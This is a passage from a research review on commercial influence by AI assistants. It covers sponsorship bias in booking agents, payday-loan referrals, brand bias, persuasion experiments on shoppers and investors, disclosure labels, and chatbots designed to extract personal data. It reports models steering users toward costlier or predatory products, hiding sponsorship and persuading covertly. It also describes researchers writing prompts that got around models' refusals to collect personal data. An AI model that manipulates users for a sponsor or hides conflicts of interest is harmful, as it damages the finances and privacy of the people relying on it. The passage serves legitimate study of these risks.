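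Wu and colleagues scaled the two money terms so that *β* and *γ* are comparable, and they report *α* as a probability. With reasoning switched on, four of the models look like this:

| Model | Baseline rate (*α*) | Response to the customer's loss (*β*) | Response to the commission (*γ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 2.57 | 0.01 |
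| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For GPT-5.1, making the purchase one standard deviation less painful to the customer raises the rate from 33 to 53 percent, while increasing the commission by one standard deviation raises it only to 41 percent. The formula cannot measure either influence well for Grok and Claude, because those models gave nearly the same answer every time.

Most of the other models also responded more to the customer's wealth than to the commission. In Inderst and Ottaviani's theory of human advisers, by contrast, a larger commission tilts the advice further. The models seem to have responded to the request to favour a sponsor, but hardly at all to the size of the commission. A provider that wanted its assistant to promote the most lucrative sales more strongly would probably have to say so in the prompt.

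The models also took only limited account of customers' wealth. On average, they recommended the expensive flight 21.4 percent of the time when the customer could afford only the cheap one, and 31.5 percent of the time when the customer could afford neither. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the expensive flight to 93 percent of the poorer customers.

### Interrupted purchases, missing labels and payday loans

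In the next test, the customer asks the assistant to book a flight with a particular airline that isn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81 to 94 percent of runs, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting. The paper gives conflicting figures for Claude 4.5 Opus, with 28 to 50 percent in the text and 56 to 90 percent in the results table.

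The sponsored flight cost at least 500 dollars more than the one the customer had asked for, whereas a cheaper or better alternative could have been worth mentioning. Wu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer presented the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one. Sponsors were chosen at random, so an even-handed assistant should favour the sponsored flight at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured it in about 95 percent of the answers that mentioned it, and Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

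The judge found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in any model's answers, but the models often left information out. In answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, they omitted its price 21 percent of the time on average, mostly because of older or weaker models such as GPT-3.5, and omitted the sponsorship 65 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, though restrained in its praise, left out the sponsorship in at least 95 percent of such answers. The system prompt didn't ask the models to disclose the sponsorship or to hide it, so a business can't assume that its assistant will disclose sponsorship unless told to. These results don't settle whether leaving it out is legally deceptive.

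Wu and colleagues ran two further tests that did not involve the booking site, telling the model to promote certain companies "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". In one test the sponsors were the study services Chegg, Brainly and Photomath, and the user asked for help with a mathematics problem that the model could solve. Every model solved it, so none withheld an answer to create business for a sponsor. But Grok 4.1 Fast promoted a study service in 47 percent of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 percent, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 percent and GPT-5.1 in none.

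In the other, the sponsors were Advance America and SpeedyCash, which make very expensive short-term loans and which, according to Wu and colleagues, language models recognise as predatory. The user needed money for rent, a laptop, a car repair or a brother's insulin, or had just gambled away their savings. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders more than 60 percent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100 percent with little or no reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1 percent of runs. GPT-5.1 had done better than Claude 4.5 Opus on homework help but did worse on loans, so a model's behaviour in one kind of conflict does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

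### A replication and a prompt that users can try

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests in May on ten models with downloadable weights, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from the original set. They wrote their software from the published description and at first got very different numbers, for three reasons:

- They gave the judge model too little room to answer. It used up its allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, so the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7 percent.
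- Several models delivered their answers in an unexpected data field, and the software stored an empty reply.
- The judge read the tested model's private reasoning along with its answer. It found the word "sponsoring" there and concluded that the model had told the customer. The rate of undisclosed sponsorship appeared to be 3 percent.

After the repairs, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in an average of 47 percent of runs, ranging from 17 percent for Phi-4-mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. They did not clearly disclose the sponsorship in 72 percent of the answers that mentioned the sponsored alternative. All ten steered richer customers toward sponsored options more often. In a separate test of GPT-3.5, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while changing the commission moved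 it by at most 6.

The broad pattern therefore holds, but the exact percentages are less reliable. When Maier and colleagues used three judge models to assess the same replies to the flight request, the sponsored rate was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the judge. Their closest numerical match with Wu and colleagues is also doubtful. They compare their GPT-3.5 baseline of 0.81 with the original 0.86, but 0.81 is in log-odds and 0.86 is a probability. Converted to a probability, their baseline is 69 percent, compared with 86 percent in the original.

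Maier and colleagues also tested what a customer could do about the steering by adding one of four short requests to the customer's message and leaving the sponsor's system prompt in place.

| Request added by the customer | Sponsored rate, ten open models | Sponsored rate, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
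| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table itself may contribute little, despite the paper's title. The most effective request also tells the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone removed nearly all the steering in the open models. Nobody tested a table without it. To give such an instruction, a customer has to know which criterion should decide the choice, and working that out is most of an adviser's job. It is easy when two flights differ only in price and much harder for the runner with wide feet. Asking the assistant to disregard sponsors looks more useful in the runner's case because it works almost as well and needs no criterion, though the customer must first suspect that there is a sponsor.

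Adding a system prompt instruction to act only in the customer's interest lowered GPT-4o's sponsored rate from 45 to 26 percent, while the table request lowered it to zero.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday lending in all 200 runs, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Maier and colleagues searched for keywords, including the general term "payday loan", and so counted warnings against such loans as promotions. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to show that. Even if they had found no errors, the true error rate could be nearly 10 percent. They argue that people in financial distress can't shop around, so neither better-informed users nor comparison websites would help, which leaves only safety training of the models. That is plausible, but they didn't try their four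 requests in the loan test.

### Obedience to the operator

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the experiment by Wu and colleagues seems to show that "LLMs follow instructions", which is good for safety, and is not evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steers anyone. It also objects that the test treats the cheapest flight as the best, when a wealthy traveller might gladly pay more for Emirates than for British Airways.

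The complaint about price is weak in this experiment because the sponsored airlines were chosen at random, so better airlines were no more likely to be sponsored. It would matter in a test with real products, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that travellers also care about things such as flight length.

The blog is right that the results don't show what deployed assistants do. On obedience, Wu and colleagues reply that their prompt only makes a suggestion. A model that recommends the cheap flight hasn't disobeyed, so the rates show how each model resolves the conflict when it has no order to follow. Wu and colleagues also tried two other wordings of the prompt and found no significant difference.

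This reply is only partly convincing. One of the other wordings was "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners", which most employees would take as an order. If the models also treated it as an order, Grok 4.1 Fast's 83 percent reflects compliance, but that doesn't explain why Claude 4.5 Opus complied so much less often with the same wording.

Better evidence comes from cases where a model that obeyed its prompt would not steer the user toward the sponsor. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases more than 90 percent of the time. Obedience doesn't predict that increase. In the loan test, the prompt asked for promotion only where it was necessary for the user's benefit. A model that followed this strictly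 would seldom send a person who had just gambled away their savings to a payday lender. Nine of the ten models made referrals like this most of the time, but the tenth applied the condition, which shows that a model can do so.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Maier and colleagues report a run without a sponsor, which Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence requires for comparison. This hardly matters for the flight results, because few models would otherwise pick a fare that costs twice as much. It matters more for the loan results, at least where the count includes general talk of payday lending, since an assistant might mention that to a desperate person even without a sponsor.

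### Agents that work for the shopper

In these experiments the model works for the seller's website. A shopper can also use their own agent, which the sponsor then has to reach through the pages it visits. According to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Wadi and Ma compared such arrangements in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026) by varying the party for whom a shopping agent acts. Wadi and Ma's subtitle gives the result: "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders". If the bias depends on the assigned role, the same model could give fair advice in one product and favor sponsors in another, and testing the model alone would not show how it behaves in a particular product.

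*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, released between August 2025 and August 2026, as agents for the user. The agents made bookings, such as flights and restaurant tables, under a standing instruction to take the cheapest option that met the user's requirements. In one version of each task, the platform moved a suitable option that cost 10 to 25 percent more to the top of the page and labelled it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you". The label changed the agents' choices only slightly.

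An agent that works for the shopper can still be influenced by sponsors. *CAVEAT* (2026) placed shopping agents in simulated marketplaces where the platform's preferred products occupied sponsored slots near the top of the search results. According to Liu's summary, agents chose the best product far less often when the marketplace used sponsored placement and similar commercial pressures. One possible reason these results differ from Liu's is that Liu's agents saw all six options on one page, while an agent in a larger marketplace has to decide how far to search.

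### A newer model and a biased question

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those that Wu and colleagues tested. In September 2026, Li ran a small experiment with one of these newer models, GPT-6 Sol, and moved the sponsor's influence to an earlier point in the conversation. One copy of the model asked the shopper a single question. A second copy, which had no information about any sponsor, then used the answer to recommend one of two products or neither. The shopper was a program that had fixed preferences and always answered truthfully.

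Li told the questioner that the platform would benefit from the sale of one product but that the questioner should remain helpful. The recommender then chose the sponsored product in 40 percent of 40 cases, the same rate as after a neutral question. The rate rose to 70 percent when Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and leave out its rival's.

An assistant can steer a shopper toward a sponsored product through its choice of questions. For example, two pairs of headphones might have the same battery life, with the sponsored pair more comfortable and the other pair better in some third respect. The questioner asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the third quality can still truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommender then picks the sponsored pair. The recommendation fits the conversation, and nobody has lied.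 A judge model checked 20 of these conversations for consistency between the answer and the recommendation and passed them all, including five in which the shopper ended up with a clearly worse choice. The same judge detected that the trade-off was missing when Li asked it about that separately, so an auditor needs to examine the questions an assistant asks as well as the products it names.

The mild instruction had no effect, which is encouraging, but the finding is narrow. The instruction applied only to the wording of a question, and it told the model to stay helpful. The finding doesn't show what GPT-6 Sol would recommend if given the booking site's prompt. The products and preferences are also invented, and the 40 cases come from only 20 distinct situations.

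### Behaviour without a sponsor

A model might also favour its provider when nobody has asked it to. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of undesirable behaviour. The tests used no system prompt and no sponsor, and other language models judged the answers. Two of the six kinds are linked fairly directly to revenue. Brand bias means presenting the provider's own products as better than competitors'. User retention means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is.

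The 14 models tested, all since superseded, showed brand bias in 29 percent of the conversations meant to provoke it and user-retention behavior in 77 percent of the conversations meant to provoke that. Rates of brand bias ranged from 1 percent for Mistral 7B to 64 percent for GPT-4, and rates of user-retention behavior ranged from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B.

The test shows that models from different companies differed enormously in their responses to the same provocative prompts. It doesn't show that some models "are explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", as Kran and colleagues conclude. A model could praise its own maker because the company trained it to, or because its training text contained a lot of the company's publicity. Warmth, too, may only reflect what raters liked during training. The percentages also don't describe ordinary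 use, since the prompts were provocative. A user who asks a chatbot to be their friend, for example, invites a friendly reply.

In *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (November 2026), Tannenbaum argues nearly the opposite, that ChatGPT by default advises buyers and is poor at selling, which is probably good for users. He searched 2023–2025 conversations with GPT models for requests to recommend or help buy something. Of 279 first replies, 63 contained recommendation wording such as "best option", and none contained a phrase that moves a sale forward, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". He also examined GPT-5.4's answers to 383 purchase-related prompts from 2026. These sales phrases never appeared when the prompt asked for a recommendation, but appeared in about 10 percent of answers when the prompt used a word such as "buy" or "order".

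These counts could miss a great deal of steering. An assistant that recommends the 1,350-dollar flight over the 600-dollar one steers the customer without mentioning carts or demos, and Tannenbaum's method would record an ordinary recommendation. He did not examine whether the recommended product was the right one or who earned money from it. The older conversations also predate advertising in ChatGPT.

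Tannenbaum has a commercial interest in the conclusion. His employer, Aiso, is associated with Javo, an AI agent trained to sell, and merchants have more reason to buy such an agent if ordinary assistants can't sell. The paper also cites his earlier study, in which Javo turned 21.6 percent more of a website's engaged visitors into customers than a general-purpose model did. He discloses the connection and acknowledges the limits of his data, but nobody without such an interest has repeated the analysis.

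His most informative evidence is a tiny experiment that offers little support for sales agents. He gave GPT-5 nano five invented shopping cases, once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. It proposed a concrete next step in all five cases as a sales representative, compared with two as an assistant, but it made a clear and correct choice of product in only three cases in either role. As a sales representative, it also offered to ship goods or hold bookings, which it had no means of doing, and it recommended a 24-month contract to a customer who might outgrow an office after six months.

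## Experiments on what shoppers choose and whether they notice

A sponsor earns money from a model's product recommendation only if someone acts on it. Since 2024, several research groups have therefore had people use assistants with sales instructions, recorded what the participants chose and asked whether they suspected anything.

### An early test with two products

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked people to make a hypothetical choice between two products after chatting with a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4. The assistant, which was instructed not to lie, asked what they wanted and then subtly argued for product A with some participants and product B with others.

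About 36 percent of participants would have switched products if the assistant had argued for the other one. People also rated the promoted product as 19 percent more attractive. Afterwards, 61 percent believed that the assistant had tried to influence them. The steering worked better on people who hadn't noticed it, but it also influenced those who had, so warnings and labels may not be enough to protect shoppers.

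### Choosing an e-book from a large catalogue

Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments that more closely resembled a real shop. They preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The 2,012 participants were Americans who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle books, averaging $7.40, and picked one to receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest.

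There were five conditions:

- **Search placement:** An ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top and no label.
- **Chat placement:** An assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasion:** The assistant wrote the descriptions itself, and its system prompt told it to "strongly nudge" people toward the sponsored book.
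- **Labelled persuasion:** The assistant had the same goal, but participants received a warning that it would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** The system prompt also told the assistant to avoid raising suspicion and to make all the descriptions similar in length.

The prompt for the persuasion condition also included an instruction not to mention sponsorship or the assistant's intent to persuade, and the concealed version added an instruction to be subtle.

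| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
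| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. When a search page listed sponsored books first, shoppers picked them at close to that rate. Replacing the search page with an assistant that also listed them first raised the rate by 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rate rose much more when the assistant was instructed to persuade shoppers.

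Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned each chat user one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. They found no significant differences between the models in how often people chose sponsored books, so the effect does not depend on one company's product. However, the researchers told the persuading models that they were taking part in an experiment, and added in the two prompts that required secrecy that participants had consented to deception. A model might be less likely to deceive a real shop's customers.

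### How the experiment scored detection

After choosing a book, each participant said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then marked the books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of marked books that were sponsored, and people who had said no scored zero. Someone who marked four books, three of them sponsored, would score 75 percent.

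The 17.9 percent in the persuasion condition is therefore an average score, not the share of people who caught the assistant. It is the 22.3 percent who reported bias multiplied by their average accuracy of 80.1 percent. Most people did not suspect bias, but those who did could usually identify the book the assistant was promoting. On the search page, people who reported bias were only 24.4 percent accurate, which is close to chance, so many of them may have imagined it.

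The labelled condition is harder to interpret. Six in ten people reported no bias even though they were warned and shown labels throughout. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it to the way the assistant argued. Another possible explanation is that the question was about bias rather than sponsorship, so a person who thought the shop was being upfront could honestly answer no. The survey had no question about whether people had seen the labels, so the 35.1 percent may understate how many knew which books were sponsored.

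The question's wording and the setting may also explain why far more people noticed steering in the experiment by Werner and colleagues. They asked whether the assistant had tried to influence the choice, and it is easier to say yes to that than to a question about bias. Favouritism is also easier to notice when an assistant discusses only two products.

### Praise for one book and doubts about the others

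To find out how the assistants persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues had three language models check the book descriptions for eleven tactics. Six of the tactics made a book more appealing than its catalogue entry justified, and five made it less appealing. A tactic counted only if all three models found it.

In the persuasion condition, the assistants used emphatic praise 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. They attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Demonstrably false praise was rare, with a difference of 3 points. In an invented example, an assistant might tell a reader who wants a detective story that the sponsored novel has exactly the kind of brooding detective they enjoy, and describe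 the next one as "a police procedural, though some readers find it slow".

Playing down the alternatives predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praising the sponsored book did. Shoppers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant gave caveats only about the unsponsored books than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points when it described the alternatives flatly and 12 points when it linked the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. Emphatic praise had no significant association with the choice.

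These figures don't prove that the doubts caused the choices. Almost every persuasive conversation contained emphatic praise, so there were few without it to compare. The assistants also chose their own tactics during each conversation. If a reader wants a short, funny novel and only the sponsored book fits, the assistant has good reason to add caveats about the other four, and the reader has good reason to pick the sponsored one whatever the assistant writes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some assistants to praise the sponsored book and others to play down its competitors. If playing down competitors works, a regulator who checks only the claims about the sponsored product will miss much of the persuasion.

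The assistants used different tactics in the concealment condition. The difference in flat descriptions fell from 42 to 8 points, at least partly because the prompt asked for descriptions of similar length. The assistants still wrote an average of 29 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, compared with 67 more in the persuasion condition.

### A book or a dollar

Participants could then keep the book they had chosen or take one dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues used this choice to test whether people valued the book or had merely given in to the assistant. In a pilot, nearly everyone preferred two dollars to the book. When the offer was one dollar, 30 to 39 percent kept the book, and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

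Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants genuinely convinced people, since people talked into an unwanted book would have taken the dollar. That is reasonable, but roughly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that most didn't care much about the book they had picked. Weak preferences are easy to shift, so an assistant would probably sway fewer people who were choosing something they badly wanted or had to pay for.

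The dollar choice also gives a lower estimate of the sponsor's gain. If people kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 23 in 100 participants in the persuasion condition chose and kept a sponsored book, compared with about 7 in 100 on the search page. The ratio is still about three to one, but the sponsor gains 16 customers per 100 participants instead of 39.

Salvi and colleagues then told participants what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them choose between the book and the dollar again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion conditions. In the unlabelled persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, while 5 switched the other way. Most people who had chosen the book therefore kept it after learning about the steering.

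The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they were probably reacting to something other than learning that the book was sponsored. The debriefing presented the study as research on manipulation by AI, which may have put them off. It also reduced the share of people who kept the book by 3.2 points in the chat placement condition, where the assistant hadn't tried to persuade anyone. The small reaction suggests that a seller would lose few completed sales if exposed, but these participants had no subscription to cancel and no later purchases to make elsewhere.

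The experiment covered one cheap product and one shopping session. Over months of use, people might come to trust an assistant more, or learn how it behaves and discount its advice. The sponsored books were chosen at random, which probably made persuasion harder, because a real advertiser would target readers likely to enjoy the book. After collecting the data, Salvi and colleagues found that they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the retail value instead. That can't have affected the results, because everyone still expected a real book when choosing.

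### Whether conversation alone raises spending

In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an assistant that was not told to persuade had little effect on which books people chose. Nobody paid for a book, so the experiment did not test whether the assistant made people spend more.

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people in a laboratory 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search, a second used ChatGPT, a third used Gemini, and a fourth used a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer people toward more expensive items within the budget.

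People who used the customised ChatGPT spent on average over one euro more than those who used ordinary search, a difference of about 7 percent of the budget. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, an assistant asked "why not invest just a bit more" in something that would last longer.

Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini had no instruction to upsell, so they test whether conversation alone raises spending. In an article for the website ProMarket, Zac and Gal report that users of these assistants also spent more than the search group, but they give a figure only for the customised version. That version had the largest effect, so the increase from ordinary assistants was smaller, and an experiment with about 66 people per group can't measure small differences well. If spending typically varied by 3 euros from person to person, which is a guess, chance alone would produce a gap of half a euro or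 more between two groups about a third of the time.

Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the assistants favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. Werner and colleagues point out that training data can also tilt recommendations, so this preference needn't reflect a commercial motive. The result for the ordinary assistants is therefore weak evidence that conversation raises spending, and even weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google intended it to.

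People who used the assistants trusted them less than others trusted ordinary search, so greater trust doesn't explain the extra spending either. They also found the task harder. But in the e-book experiment, people rated the chat assistants more highly than the search page. One difference is that the book assistant was part of the shop and displayed the products itself.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments on an online retail platform that suggest a different way AI could raise spending. The AI tools increased the number of purchases but left the average value of a shopping basket largely unchanged. According to Columbia Business School, the share of visitors who bought something rose by as much as 22 percent. The total gain was about five dollars per consumer per year, counting only the four tools that increased sales.

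Customers on this platform therefore spent more by buying more often, not by choosing more expensive goods. But the tools included better product descriptions as well as chatbots, so the whole gain can't be attributed to conversation. Some customers may also have shifted purchases to the platform from elsewhere, in which case their total spending rose by less than five dollars, or not at all.

Together, these studies give evidence that an assistant with sales instructions can change what people buy, but much weaker evidence that conversation alone makes them spend more.

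### What a "Sponsored" label does

A label can help only if people see it and understand it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *GenAI Advertising*, later retitled *Ads That Talk Back*, by placing advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. The chatbot sorted each request into one of 576 topics, picked one of ten products for that topic at random, and mentioned the product in its reply. For example, a question about visiting Seoul could produce an itinerary that also promoted a travel company.

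Each of the 179 participants used a version of the chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Among those shown labelled advertisements, 49 percent noticed no advertising, though with about 60 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be from 36 to 62 percent. The disclosure was in the bottom right corner of the screen and very few people clicked on it, so a more prominent one might work better. But people often noticed that the chatbot had mentioned a product without thinking of it as an advertisement, so visibility wasn't the only obstacle.

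Tang and colleagues also found that people rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with no advertisements. Once they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive. A provider that judged its product by user ratings would therefore have a reason to leave advertisements unlabelled. The experiment did not measure what people bought.

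The main evidence on whether labels change people's choices comes from the labelled condition in the e-book experiment. With the warning and labels, 55.5 percent of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent without them. This 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect, since the true change could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 15.2 points and a rise of 3.8. Salvi and colleagues also collected the unlabelled data in January 2026 and the labelled data in February, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

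Despite these doubts, labels didn't remove most of the assistant's influence. Even a fall of 15.2 percentage points would leave 46 percent of people choosing a sponsored book, about twice the rate on the search page. Some of the assistants also made the label help the sponsor by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

However, people who ignored the label weren't necessarily making a mistake. The sponsored books were as good as the others on average and cost the participants nothing, so someone could understand the label and still want a sponsored book.

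A fuller disclosure had a much larger effect in an experiment on political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the bot's instructions, which included the position to argue for, the method to use and an order to hide its goal. The bot behaved identically in all three groups.

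Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, it rose by 13.1 points, practically the same. Almost everyone in all three groups knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the label gave them no new information. When people saw the instructions as well, support rose by only 6.3 points. This group also thought of more counterarguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

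The e-book experiment also warned people that the chatbot would promote certain products, but that warning had nothing like this effect. This may be because it didn't explain how the chatbot would argue, which people may need to know to resist. People may also defend their political opinions more firmly than their choice of a free book. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the bot's intent, its method and its instruction to hide its goal together, so they can't say which part mattered. They also didn't test the disclosure on shoppers. Even this disclosure left half of the bot's influence intact, and people may pay less attention to it after seeing it many times.

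### Whether buyers end up worse off

An assistant can change what people buy without harming them. In the e-book experiment, participants in every condition were about equally confident that their book suited them and about equally likely to say they would read it. This is unsurprising because a computer chose the sponsored books at random from a list of popular titles. The experiment shows that assistants can redirect sales from one seller to another, but it can't show how much buyers lose when the sponsored product is worse.

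The clothing experiment comes closer to showing harm, because people who used an assistant paid more for items with similar Amazon ratings. But an average rating is a crude measure of quality, and it doesn't show whether a shirt fits a particular buyer, how long it lasts or whether the brand is worth an extra euro to them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* finds that returns didn't increase and customer ratings didn't fall after the retail platform introduced the AI tools. That is reassuring about tools that help people find products, although customers rarely return a product because they could have bought a similar one for less.

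To measure harm properly, researchers need a choice with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed one in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants first decided how much to invest regularly, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value. For any given amount invested, one fund was better whatever the market did, but this was hard to see.

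An invented example shows why. Suppose fund A charges 1 dollar per purchase and takes 8 percent at the end, while fund B charges 4 dollars per purchase and takes 2 percent. A person who invests 100 dollars at a time gets

$$(100 - 1) \times 0.92 = 91.08 \quad \text{from A, and} \quad (100 - 4) \times 0.98 = 94.08 \quad \text{from B}$$

for each payment if the market stays flat. If the market doubles, both results double, so B is still better by the same proportion. For a person who invests less than 50 dollars at a time, A is always better.

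Some participants chose alone, and others consulted a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini that had instructions to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. Compared with participants who chose alone, the share choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted that fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one.

In another condition, the chatbot appeared to come from the investor's bank, and investors learned that the bank had a financial interest in their decision. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor picked the promoted fund. The disclosure did not weaken the chatbot's influence, even though investors, unlike readers choosing a free book, had good reason to be careful. Knowing that an adviser has an interest doesn't tell a person which fund is better, and someone who can't work that out may still see the advice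 as their best guide.

Greubel and colleagues also paid other participants a commission to give the same advice. These human advisers influenced investors too, but less than the bank's chatbot did. When the promoted fund was the worse one, the chatbot reduced good choices by 13.6 points more than the human advisers did. People who worked as financial advisers influenced investors more than the amateurs did, but still less than the chatbot.

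These results suggest that a steered chatbot would have to promote the better fund about 55 percent of the time for customers to choose as well as they would with no advice. If the seller's interest matched the customer's half the time, customers would make about 3 percentage points fewer good choices than with no advice. This estimate counts all mistakes equally, although some cost more than others. Real commissions may not favor the better product often enough, since Greubel and colleagues cite studies of insurance agents and brokers who had a financial reason to recommend the strictly worse product, and did.

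## Evidence on chatbots that draw out personal information

Assistants may also influence what people reveal about themselves. Elicited disclosure is information that people reveal because the assistant asked for it or encouraged them to share it.

### Why people tell a chatbot more than a form

A chatbot can base each question on the user's last answer, whereas a form asks everyone the same questions, and most people are used to leaving some of them blank. If someone writes that they want to change jobs, the chatbot can ask what is wrong with their current one and, if they mention their colleagues, what happened with them. The answers also include context. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conversation about health may reveal the cause of an illness as well as its name, for instance that a person contracted HIV by injecting drugs.

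People also tend to share more about themselves with someone who has confided in them. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which participants disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. Promising better help is a simpler way to encourage disclosure, because extra detail often does improve the advice.

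A chatbot that seems empathetic can lead people to disclose more even when they don't believe it cares about them. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American users, most of whom thought that an AI system could neither share their feelings nor care about them. They still told chatbots more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because the chatbots seemed to understand their situations in depth and gave useful help. The interviews can't show how common this is, since Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had perceived empathy in a chatbot.

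### An experiment with chatbots built to extract data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) measured how much more personal information people disclose when a chatbot is designed to draw it out, in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They recruited 600 people online, dropped 98 who failed attention checks, barely chatted or gave the same survey answer throughout, and analysed the remaining 502. Each participant talked to one of twelve chatbots, assigned at random, about any topic they liked. Participants learned the purpose of the study only afterwards, and could then withdraw their data.

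The twelve chatbots combined three open-weight models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3) with four designs:

- **Benign:** The chatbot had ordinary instructions to converse with the user.
- **Direct:** It openly asked for personal information in every exchange.
- **User-benefit:** It first dealt with the user's request and then asked for personal information.
- **Reciprocal:** It also helped and asked, but it responded with empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judgement and promised confidentiality.

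All three models refused when Zhan and colleagues simply told them to collect personal information, so the researchers wrote system prompts that got around the refusals. They then used software to search the conversations for 103 categories of personal data, from names to credit card numbers. A researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results agreed closely with the software's.

| Design | Personal data revealed | Perceived privacy risk | Conversations in which users voiced discomfort | Confirmed cases of false data |
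|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | Lower | Not reported | 3 |
| Direct | Most | Higher | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefit | About as much as direct | Higher | 19% | 17 |
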